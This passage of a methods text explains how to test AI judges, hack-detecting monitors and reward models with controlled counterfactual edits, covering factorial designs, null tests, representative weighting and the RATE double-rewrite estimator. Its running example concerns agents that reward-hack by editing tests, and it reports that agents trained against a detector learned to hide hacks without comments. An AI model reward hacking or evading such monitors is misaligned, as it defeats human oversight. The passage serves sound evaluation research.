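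Sometimes the tester can't use every version of each base text, for example because people have to check each one. With three attributes, the tester can randomly assign half of the base texts to the four combinations with *C* = *AB* and the other half to the four with *C* = −*AB*. Each base text then needs only four versions, but the whole set covers all eight combinations. The tester can still estimate the main effects and two-way interactions from comparisons within base texts. Only the three-way interaction is mixed up with differences between the two groups of base texts.

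Versions of one base text are not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a tester makes ten edited pairs from each of 50 base texts, which gives 500 differences in score. If differences from the same base text have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 are worth about as much as 91 independent ones:

$$\frac{500}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 91.$$

Treating all 500 differences as independent would make the confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. The simplest remedy is to average the ten differences from each of the 50 base texts and calculate the interval from those averages. Another is to resample whole base texts, together with all their versions. With either method, adding base texts usually improves precision more than adding versions.

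Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) followed this rule when testing AI judges in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They resampled tasks and never counted the same pair in reversed order as a second independent case. They also spread the conditions of their main study over 12 blocks of time, so that a change in how the model was running would be less likely to affect one condition more than another.

### Presentation order and identical pairs

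A judge that compares two answers may favour one because it comes first or second, so order is another attribute to vary. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders. Usami and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, so neither answer should have won. Llama-3.1-8B always chose a winner, but it chose the same position both times in 58 pairs and the same answer in only two. Qwen2.5-14B also chose a winner almost every time, but it chose the same answer in 27 pairs and the same position in 32. The two judges had nearly the same rate of false preferences, although Llama was responding almost entirely to position and Qwen partly to wording.

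Order can also interact with the judge's instructions. Usami and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B judge 102 pairs of a better and a worse answer, using either a neutral prompt or a stricter one. The stricter prompt reduced the share of correct choices from 87.3% to 46.1% in one order, but only from 77.5% to 71.6% in the other. A test with only one order would have found either a very large effect of the prompt or a small one. Usami and colleagues caution that the service may have changed during the run, or earlier requests may have influenced later ones, and that either could have contributed to the difference.

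A pair of identical answers provides a null test, a case where the correct effect is known to be zero. The judge should declare a tie, so any preference comes from the judge or the software around it. In the same study, two judges with two prompts each showed no preference in any of 102 identical pairs. That result puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at 1 − 0.05<sup>1/102</sup>, or 2.9%. A tester who wants a limit of 1% needs about 300 identical pairs without an error. When Usami and colleagues tried gpt-oss-120b on the same items, it stated a preference in two of 102 pairs (2.0%) with the neutral prompt. The upper limit was 6.0%, above the 5% they had set in advance.

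Blank answers can distort this test. Llama-3.1-8B marked all 40 identical pairs of ordinary text as ties, but it picked a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs of answers containing only spaces. Pooling the three groups gives an error rate of 67%, even though the judge made no errors on ordinary text.

As with invariance, a perfect result on the null test doesn't show that a judge is useful. With the strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on identical pairs but chose the better answer in only 58.8% of comparisons, against 82.4% with the neutral prompt. The strict prompt reduced wrong choices from 35 to 16 out of 204 but increased ties from one to 67. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong choice does compared with a tie.

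An average can hide a failure on one kind of task. Usami and colleagues tested another judge on 485 new items, and overall it passed both the null test and the usefulness test. But with the strict prompt, it agreed with the benchmark in only 58 of 154 comparisons about following precise instructions. Interactions with task type are therefore also worth reporting.

### The monitor's own prompt and rating scale

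A prompted judge has settings, including the wording of its instructions and the scale it uses. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) measured the influence of such settings with a factorial design, combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales to make 120 judges. Each judge rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff then converted all the ratings to a scale of 1 to 7 and compared them with average human ratings.

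Most judges were close to the human ratings, with an average deviation of 0.11 points. But changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced this error, so the effect of the scale depended on the prompt.

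Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and changed little with the design, but the kind of mistake changed much more. With detailed prompts, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. The accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high, because the judges' near-unanimous votes determined the correct label for 553 of the 600 answers.

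A rating scale that adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect the difference between two versions' scores, but one that changes how strongly the judge responds to the attribute does. The tester can detect this by varying the prompt and the scale as part of the design and checking whether they interact with the hack, the wording or the other attributes. If the monitor will only run with one prompt and one scale, the tester can use just those, but the results then apply only to that setup. Usami and colleagues count a judge as new after any change to the model, prompt template, grading instructions, sampling settings, output parser or serving software.

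Studies that use several judges often leave out interactions. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the MT-Bench questions and graded one another. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers and those of Gemini 3 Flash the same average score, 8.02 out of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen's answers an average of 5.99 and Gemini's 8.68, a difference of 2.69 points.

Zhu and colleagues analyse each model's answers separately and treat each judge's bias as constant within each set of answers. If a judge is harsher on some questions than on others, that interaction goes into the residual, along with random noise. On MT-Bench, the residual variance was larger than the variance between judges for all five models. Their proposed method assigns judges to answers in rotation, which cancels the constant part of each judge's bias at no extra cost but isn't guaranteed to cancel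 interactions. To separate interactions from noise, a tester can have each judge score the same text several times. Differences between repeats are noise, and a consistent difference between judges in their response to an edit is an interaction.

### Brunswik's objection to artificial combinations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected that factorial designs create situations that people rarely or never meet. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), he granted that factorial design was an advance because it varied several things together, but argued that it does not ensure that the experiment's situations represent the ones outside it. In a passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) reproduces, he called factorial design an elaborate case of the artificial designs he wanted to replace.

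Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) explain the objection in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*. Some attributes tend to occur together in nature, and people learn to use those connections. A factorial design removes the connections by making every combination equally frequent, and it can produce combinations that are impossible in the real world. An experiment may then fail to show how people judge in ordinary conditions. Brunswik also saw a double standard in psychology, since researchers sampled people carefully but generalised freely from situations they had made up.

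Brunswik's alternative was to sample situations as they occur. In a study published in 1944, an experimenter followed a student through her daily life for four weeks. At random moments, the experimenter asked her to estimate the size of the object she was looking at, then measured its real size and distance. This produced 180 situations in their natural proportions. Brunswik proposed to separate the influence of the variables afterwards by statistical analysis.

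For a monitor, the equivalent is a random sample of real transcripts. Attributes that often occur together in the sample are hard to separate afterwards. If half of the sampled transcripts contained hacks, and alarming words appeared in 90% of those and 20% of the rest, the two attributes would have a correlation of 0.70. Estimating the hack effect in a model without an interaction would then take about twice as many transcripts as if the attributes were uncorrelated. If every hack came with alarming words, no amount of data would show how the detector responds to a plainly worded hack. The analysis can also adjust only for features that someone has thought to record.

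It isn't always clear what to sample from. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* shows that the choice of reference class, the set of situations the sample is supposed to represent, can change the conclusions. A tester might sample last month's transcripts, one customer's transcripts, or only those an earlier filter flagged, and the share with alarming words could be different in each.

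Brunswik's objection is strongest for combinations that cannot occur. Suppose a tester crosses "the test file is read-only" with "the agent edits the test file". The software prevents the agent from editing a read-only file, so the monitor's score on that combination has no bearing on its performance in use. The tester should leave that combination out and accept that the interaction between the two attributes has no meaning.

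The case for leaving out rare combinations is weaker, because they may not stay rare. When Jiang and colleagues trained an agent against a detector, hacks with almost no comments appeared. A sample taken before the training would have included few such hacks, but a factorial design that included comments as an attribute would have given them as much weight as any other kind.

### Weighting by natural frequencies

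Brunswik expected researchers to combine the two approaches, for example by adding representative features to a factorial design. Political scientists have since developed a way to do this for conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented profiles with randomly varied attributes, such as political candidates who differ in age, party, gender and policies. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, showed how to estimate the effect of each attribute averaged over all the others. They noted that the choice of weights matters, but recommended weighting all combinations equally unless there was a strong reason not to.

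De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. They found that 88% used the default of giving every setting of an attribute the same probability, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice. Equal weights give the wrong answer for a real population when the attribute of interest interacts with others and the real mix is far from equal. To calculate the error, they multiply each interaction by the difference between the equal and real frequencies and add up the products, as in the calculation that turned 57.5 into 47.5.

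One study reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 people each compared ten pairs of candidates who varied on 13 attributes. With equal weights, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 percentage points, which is almost nothing. But equal weights made two-thirds of the Republican profiles neutral or pro-choice on abortion, when only three of 296 Republican members of Congress held those positions. When the profiles were weighted to resemble real Republican members, being a woman lowered the chance by 1.98 points. When they were weighted to resemble real Democrats, it raised the chance by 5.69 points. The estimate near zero had averaged over effects in opposite directions. For presidential candidates, the weighting made little difference because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

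The weighted figures are less certain than they look. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the original answers and simulated what surveys with realistic profiles would have found, instead of running a new survey. Their confidence intervals therefore don't include uncertainty about the model itself. A direct reanalysis of the original answers, with both offices combined, gave similar estimates, but the intervals included zero for both parties. The weights also describe elected members, not everyone who stood for election.

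A tester can apply the weights after the test or build them into its design. If the test covered every combination, the tester can recalculate the average for any mix, though unequal weights can make it less precise. In the detector example, weighting the two wordings 10 to 90 makes the standard error 28% larger than weighting them equally, because most of the weight falls on half of the data. To build the weights into the design, the tester can use the approach De la Cuesta and colleagues describe, which gives each value of the attribute of interest the same probability and draws the other attributes from their real distribution. Adding hacks to a random sample of real honest transcripts does almost exactly this, since the transcripts have natural wording, lengths and topics. The resulting average applies to honest transcripts, which may differ from those in which agents actually hack.

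A tester may need to know how often attributes occur together, not just how often each one occurs. If 90% of natural hacks contain alarming words and 70% are long, those figures don't show how many have both attributes. Separate frequencies give the right average only if there are no interactions among three or more attributes. If such interactions are likely, the tester needs the frequencies of the combinations, which requires a larger sample of natural cases.

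When nobody knows the natural mix, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend calculating the effect for several plausible mixes. For the detector, the hack effect is 70 if no texts contain alarming words and 45 if all of them do. Every possible mix gives an effect from 45 to 70, so the tester can report that range without knowing how often alarming words occur.

### How conjoint results compare with real behaviour

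Weighting corrects the mix of profiles, but people might still respond differently to invented profiles than to real cases. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, checked this against Swiss citizenship votes. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities voted by secret ballot on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, so the researchers knew what information the voters had. In 2014 they showed 1,979 citizens of those municipalities invented applicants described by the same attributes, using five survey designs.

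The most accurate design showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked people to accept or reject each one. Its estimates of 21 attribute effects differed from those in the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most. In the real votes, voters were 15 to 19 points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands, and this design reproduced that difference almost exactly.

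Close resemblance to the real task did not guarantee accurate results. The design most like the leaflets, a short paragraph about one applicant, showed no statistically significant effect of origin. People seem to have paid less attention to it, since 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% in the best design. The choice of respondents mattered even more. When students and staff at a Zurich university took a version of the survey that had worked fairly well with the main sample, the largest error was 28 points, and the results showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants.

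Even the best design underestimated how often voters rejected applicants, implying a rejection rate of 21% when the real rate was 37%. A test of a monitor could similarly measure the effect of a hack accurately but misjudge how often the monitor will raise an alarm.

Other comparisons have been less encouraging. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked people in Hungary how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data under various conditions. Nine months later, 769 of the same people were actually asked to donate their data. Stated willingness was only moderately related to what people did, with a correlation measure of 0.28, and different characteristics predicted willingness and donation. Kmetty and Stefkovics describe the earlier evidence on vignette experiments as mixed.

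Some of the reasons for these failures don't apply to monitors. A survey respondent can promise to do something and then find it too much trouble, but a monitor performs the same calculation in a test as in use. The Zurich result is more relevant, because the respondents in a conjoint experiment correspond to the monitor and the profiles to the texts. Realistic profiles did not help when the wrong people judged them, and similarly, realistic transcripts will not make up for testing a different model or prompt from the one the developer will use.

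## Producing versions that differ in one attribute

After choosing the attributes and combinations, the tester can produce the texts by filling in templates, applying fixed rules to existing texts, paying people to edit them, or having a language model rewrite them. Templates and rules give the most control over the wording. People and language models can change attributes that rules can't, but they also change more of the text.

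### Templates and rules

A template is a sentence with a gap. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) put a gap before the noun in sentences such as a definition of a cartoonist, then filled it with the names of six racial groups in turn. Every other word stays the same, so no other difference in wording can explain a change in a classifier's output.

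Adding a word that names a group can make a sentence sound more unusual for one group than for another. On one set of templates, most of the sentiment classifiers mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often than average when the sentences named White people. Kohankhaki and colleagues hypothesize that the cause was the phrasing rather than a bias against White people, since English texts seldom state that someone is White. Templates for agent transcripts could have the same fault. An honest agent rarely writes that it hasn't changed the tests, so a monitor might react to the oddity of such a sentence.

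A rule makes a fixed change to an existing text, such as swapping the order of two answers or adding formatting. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, use both rules and rewriting by a language model to find which surface changes affect a panel of AI judges. A rule gives the same result every time, and a program can confirm that the rest of the text is identical. However, rules work only for attributes that show up in predictable words or positions. Deleting every exclamation mark, for example, may still leave other signs of enthusiasm in the text. Replacing even a few words can also change two attributes at once. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the example of "a gay man", where replacing the whole phrase changes both sexual orientation and gender.

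### Edits by people

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to edit restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each worker received a review and a goal for changing what it said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. In a simplified example, the review is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". A worker asked for a negative opinion of the food calls the lobster terrible, and one asked to remove the opinion of the food leaves the lobster out. The editing expanded the set from 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts.

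Five workers then labelled the four aspects in every text. The majority label for the target aspect matched the editing goal in 99% of the edits. The labels also show whether an edit disturbed one of the other three aspects, but not whether it changed the length or style. Many of the edits were large, with edit distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77 on a scale where 0 means an unchanged text.

Workers also gave each text a star rating, which shows how much a model's score should change. Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and changing the service raised them by 0.98. The predictions of BERT, trained on these ratings, rose by 1.90 stars for food and 1.42 for service. BERT therefore responded to food about as much as people did but about 45% too strongly to service, which its scores alone could not have shown.

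### Rewriting by a language model

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and approximates them with a language model's rewrites. Such rewrites cost little and can change attributes like tone or helpfulness. Their main weakness is that they may also change attributes that were meant to stay the same.

A rewrite can also fail to make the intended change. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) sorts failed edits of product reviews into four kinds. Some make the sentence negative without changing the opinion of the chosen aspect, as when "bad laptop" replaces "easy to use". Others leave contradictory phrases such as "poor and smooth", change facts such as the price, or read badly. A check that tests only whether the sentence became negative would accept the "bad laptop" edit.

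Language models have trouble rewriting a text to change an attribute that doesn't apply to it. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. The rewritten question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". GPT-4o also often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, until the researchers added an instruction not to.

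### Effects on texts with and without the attribute

The average treatment effect (ATE) averages the change in score over all texts, whether or not they had the attribute to begin with. A tester can also calculate it separately for the two groups. In the earlier notation, with *W* describing the original text, the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU) are

$$\text{ATT} = E[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1],$$

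$$\text{ATU} = E[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0].$$

Both subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it. If a share *p* of the texts have the attribute, ATE = *p* × ATT + (1 − *p*) × ATU.

The ATT and the ATU differ when the attribute's effect depends on something that is more common in one group. For the hack detector in the earlier example, removing hacks from the transcripts that had them gave the ATT, 47.5 points, and adding hacks to the honest transcripts gave the ATU, 65 points. With equal numbers of each kind of transcript, the ATE is 56.25 points. Reber and colleagues found substantial differences between the ATT and the ATU when they measured how reward models respond to helpfulness.

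### Comparing averages, one rewrite and two rewrites

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, is designed for rewriters that make off-target changes. They compare it with two simpler estimators. The naive estimator is the plain comparison of average scores between texts with and without the attribute. For the other two, let Re(*y*, *w*) be the rewriter's output when the instruction is to give text *y* the attribute value *w*. The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite. RATE uses a double rewrite, in which the model rewrites the rewrite to restore the original attribute value, and compares the two rewritten texts. Leaving out the prompt *x*, the estimated effect for one text is:

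| Estimator | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$ |
| Double rewrite | $R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$ | $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$ |

Averaging over texts that have the attribute estimates the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), averaging over those that lack it estimates the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU), and averaging over all texts estimates the average treatment effect (ATE).

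In the test that tied typos to initial vowels, two of the film reviews received these scores:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Opens with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The first review opened with "It" and contained typos. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and corrected the typos, then put "It was" back in the second rewrite. With a single rewrite, the original is compared with a version that also has no typos, so the difference of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 makes opening with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points. With a double rewrite, both texts are free of typos and the difference is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

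In the second review, the first rewrite changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and the second changed that to "My ex-girlfriend". The relationship has ended in both rewrites, so the two texts that the double rewrite compares share this off-target change too. For the two reviews together, the naive estimate is −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.05.

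### The two assumptions behind RATE

To show when the errors cancel, Reber and colleagues divide a text's other attributes into those that rewriting never changes (*Z*) and those it may change (*ξ*, or xi). In the example, the film under review is in *Z* and the typos are in *ξ*.

They assume that the off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter must be just as likely to fix typos when it adds an initial vowel as when it removes one. They also assume that the off-target attributes add to the score without interacting with the target attribute or with *Z*:

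$$R = A(W,Z) + B(\xi).$$

Let *v* be the value of *ξ* in the original, and let *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> be its values after the first and second rewrites. For a text that has the attribute, the single rewrite gives

$$A(1,Z) - A(0,Z) + B(v) - B(e_1),$$

and the double rewrite gives

$$A(1,Z) - A(0,Z) + B(e_2) - B(e_1).$$

The first two terms are the effect the tester wants to measure. In the single rewrite, the rest is the difference between the original's typos and the rewrite's clean spelling, which was −2.0 in the example and does not disappear when the tester averages over more texts. In the double rewrite, *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> come from the same distribution, so *B*(*e*<sub>2</sub>) − *B*(*e*<sub>1</sub>) averages to zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then unbiased and that its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the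 number of texts. They say these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the proof only shows that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give the right answer.

### Tests with known answers

As Reber and colleagues misspelled more of the words in the typo test, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should respond only to how positive a text is. They drew sets of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated. In the first set they were unrelated, and in the last every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation grew. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate gradually became more negative.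 The classifier's true response to length may not be exactly zero, so the steadiness of the double-rewrite estimate is better evidence of its accuracy than its closeness to zero.

They ran a similar test on helpfulness, an attribute that should matter. Using 5,148 responses that people had rated for helpfulness and complexity, they made the helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. As they did, the naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness grew. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, though the double-rewrite estimate varied less than the other.

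On leading reward models, naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly a product of comparing averages. They print scores for eight randomly chosen answers from an online forum that show how this can happen. The naive estimate for these answers is 0.014, the single-rewrite estimate is 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.002. One original, a short answer about video games without capital letters, scored 0.117. A longer, tidier rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147, so most of the gain came from changes that remained after shortening. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect for reward models in general.

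### When errors depend on the direction

Suppose a lie detector's score doesn't depend on the confidence figure in an answer but rises by 6 points if the answer contains hedges such as "perhaps". The tester wants to measure the effect of saying "90% sure" instead of "60% sure", which is zero. But the rewriter also adds hedges when it lowers the figure and removes them when it raises it. A confident answer then scores 20, its less confident rewrite 26, and the rewrite of that 20 again. Both estimators give 20 − 26 = −6. Rewriting twice doesn't remove the error, because the second rewrite reverses the change in hedges along with the change in the figure.

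If the rewriter adds hedges but never removes them, the result depends on the original answer. A confident answer gains hedges in the first rewrite and keeps them in the second, so the difference is 26 − 26 = 0. An unconfident answer without hedges scores 20 after the first rewrite and gains hedges in the second, so the difference is 20 − 26 = −6. The tester would report an ATT of 0 and an ATU of −6 and might wrongly conclude that the detector treats the two groups of answers differently.

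One rewrite in Reber and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. The original text listed what a degree in criminal justice enables someone to do. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" into "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the meaning, and the score rose to 0.109. With the double rewrite, the estimated effect of sentiment on this text's score is 0.070, but the negative version also reversed a factual claim.

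He, Wu and colleagues (*RewardExplainer*, 2026) provide evidence that removing a behaviour is harder than adding one. Using 50 pairs of responses, they had GPT-5-mini add a behaviour to one response or remove it from another, and rated each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it made the intended change and preserved everything else. With a plain instruction, additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97. This difference makes it doubtful that editing errors are the same for additions and removals, though the ratings don't measure how much those errors change a reward model's score.

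He and colleagues reduced the gap by having a language model first find the passages that contained the behaviour, so that the rewriter could edit near them. Removals then averaged 9.32 and additions 9.60. The procedure also discarded unclear cases, which may account for some of the improvement. Even with this method, one rewrite meant only to stop a response from opening with its answer also deleted a closing offer of further help. The score fell from 7.06 to 5.75, and one can't tell from this pair how much of the drop came from the missing offer.

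### When errors build up

RATE's proof treats the errors of the second rewrite as a fresh draw from the same distribution as those of the first, which may not hold for repeated rewriting. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models that paraphrased texts 15 times in a row settled into alternating between two groups of similar wordings. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reviews related work, including an experiment in which a model repeatedly restructured code. The code changed a lot at first, but later versions became increasingly similar.

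RATE works well if most off-target changes happen in the first rewrite, as with the typos. If the second rewrite adds polish that raises the score by *c* points, the ATT estimate is *c* too high and the ATU estimate is *c* too low. These errors cancel in the ATE only if half of the texts have the attribute. If 80% do, the ATE estimate is 0.8*c* − 0.2*c* = 0.6*c* too high. One way to avoid this is to rewrite each original once in each direction and compare the two results, but an instruction to make an already positive text positive may produce exaggerated praise.

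### Results that hold only for rewritten text

Even when the rewriter makes the same off-target changes in both directions, those changes can interact with the target attribute. Suppose a tester uses RATE on the hack detector, and the rewriter always replaces alarming words with plain ones. A transcript with a hack and alarming words scores 85. The first rewrite removes both the hack and the alarming words, and scores 10. The second puts the hack back in plain wording, and scores 80. The single-rewrite estimate is 85 − 10 = 75 and the double-rewrite estimate is 80 − 10 = 70. But the original would score 40 if only the hack were removed, so the hack's effect in the original wording is only 85 − 40 = 45.

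The figure of 70 is correct for plainly worded transcripts, the only kind this rewriter produces. RATE estimates the effect in text as the rewriter would phrase it, which equals the effect in the original text only if the two assumptions hold. To look for a difference, a tester can edit a sample of the originals by hand, leaving their wording and mistakes alone, and compare the resulting estimate with RATE's.

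### Attributes that cannot be separated

Some attributes cannot change alone. A longer version of a text has extra words, and those words must repeat, explain or add something. Total cholesterol poses a similar problem in medicine because it combines LDL and HDL cholesterol. Lowering LDL can affect health differently from lowering HDL, so the effect of a change in total cholesterol depends on how the total changed. Likewise, the effect of length depends on whether the extra words are padding, examples or evidence. Reber and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to make answers longer or shorter and change nothing else, so their estimate applies to whatever GPT-4o added or cut. A tester who needs a clearer result can test narrower attributes, such as a repeated sentence or an additional correct example.

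The same applies to the example of confidence and hedges. If the tester counts hedging as part of confidence, −6 is the right answer and the hedges are not an error. The tester has to choose a definition before the test, because they cannot tell from the score which one is right.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, state a condition for estimating the effect of an attribute separately from the rest of the text. If *a* is the attribute and *a*<sup>c</sup> is everything else in the text, then

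$$0 < P(a = 1 \mid a^c) < 1.$$

Overlap means that the attribute has some chance of being present and some chance of being absent, whatever the rest of the text contains. It fails when the rest of the text determines whether the attribute is present. For example, an agent without write access to a test file cannot delete it, so adding the deletion would require changing the agent's permissions too.

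In that case, the tester may still be able to measure the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), because every transcript in which an agent deleted the file can have a version in which it did not, even though some honest transcripts cannot have a version with the deletion. The result applies only to agents that had access.

Lin and colleagues also distinguish the isolated effect of an attribute from its natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies it. For example, texts with factual errors may also tend to be inflammatory. Testing whether a monitor responds to the errors themselves requires the isolated effect. Edits that hold the tone constant will not measure the natural effect, which is how the monitor's scores differ in actual use between texts with and without errors.

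### Checking the edits

The tester has to check that only the target attribute differs between the two texts whose scores will be subtracted. For a single rewrite, these are the original and the rewrite. For RATE, they are the two rewritten texts, so a spelling difference between them and the original doesn't matter if RATE's assumptions hold.

Programs can check the simplest edits. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) required each edit to replace one value in a sentence and leave the surrounding structure alone. A language model did the main check, and a limit on the change in length helped catch additions. Replacing "48" with "48 of her closest friends" would fail. For freer rewrites, a program can compare the average length, number of typos and amount of formatting in the two versions. A consistent difference in any of these is an off-target change, but the program finds only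 the differences it was written to measure.

RATE provides a more general check. If rewriting changed only the target attribute, a second rewrite that restored the target would also restore the original scores. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of chatbot responses and then changed it back, the scores did not return to their original values, so the rewrites must have changed something else. But a restored score does not prove that the rewrites changed only the target. In the lie detector example, the score returned to exactly 20 even though the estimate was wrong, because the second rewrite removed the hedges that the first had added.

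Even an edit that changes only the target attribute also changes the wording, and a model may react to the new wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed the answer in 14.1%. Without this comparison, the first figure would have looked like evidence that the model was sensitive to gender.

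Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The shares have to match because paraphrases that change more text have larger effects. On one question about patients' care, a model changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the text and in 14% when it altered 60%. When they applied this comparison to a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect than paraphrasing. The tests used 100 patient descriptions, so they could have missed small effects. A paraphrase that changes the meaning also makes a real effect harder to detect.

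Random reactions to wording increase the number of changed verdicts, but they tend to cancel out when effects are averaged because they go in both directions. Yang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-32B whether the subjects of biographies were professors or nurses. Switching the subject's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But switching it to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a consistent shift that was usually too small to change the answer.

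Collecting more pairs does not correct faulty edits. Shin and Sala prove a bound on the error in their estimate of how a panel of judges responds to surface changes. The part of the bound that comes from having a limited number of pairs shrinks as more are added, but the part that covers systematic errors, such as edits that accidentally change the quality of the answer, stays the same.

Someone also has to check whether each edit succeeded. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a second instance of the editing model checked the edited transcripts, so it may have missed the same things as the first. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini also rated its own edits, but GPT-4.1-mini rated them too. Both gave removals a lower average rating than additions (8.43 against 9.44 from GPT-4.1-mini), so the difference does not depend on GPT-5-mini rating its own work. But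 both raters are OpenAI models and may share blind spots.

People can judge at least a sample of the edited versions. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), human annotators received edited papers with the edits highlighted. Highlighting makes it practical to check a long document, but it can draw attention away from changes that aren't highlighted, so a program should compare the versions word by word and mark every difference. The annotators can then answer separately whether the target attribute changed and whether anything else that matters did.

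## Measuring what reward models respond to

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models and found that length mattered less than comparisons of averages had suggested. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting to test five attributes, and asked people which version of each answer they preferred. The human preferences are needed because a reward model can be right to respond to an attribute. If people find lists easier to read, for example, it should score lists somewhat higher.

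### Five exaggerated attributes

The attributes were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones). Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each attribute. For length, structure and jargon, they took real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that state an opinion, and for vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research.

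GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the attribute being tested, then rewrote that version to reduce the attribute. Four reward models and three AI judges compared the two rewrites. Three people also compared each pair, choosing the better version or declaring a tie, and the majority vote determined the human preference. Online workers did this for four of the attributes, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

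The study reports how often a model preferred the exaggerated version and how often its choice differed from the human majority. Both figures are necessary because the model and the human majority could each prefer the exaggerated version in half of the pairs without agreeing on any pair.

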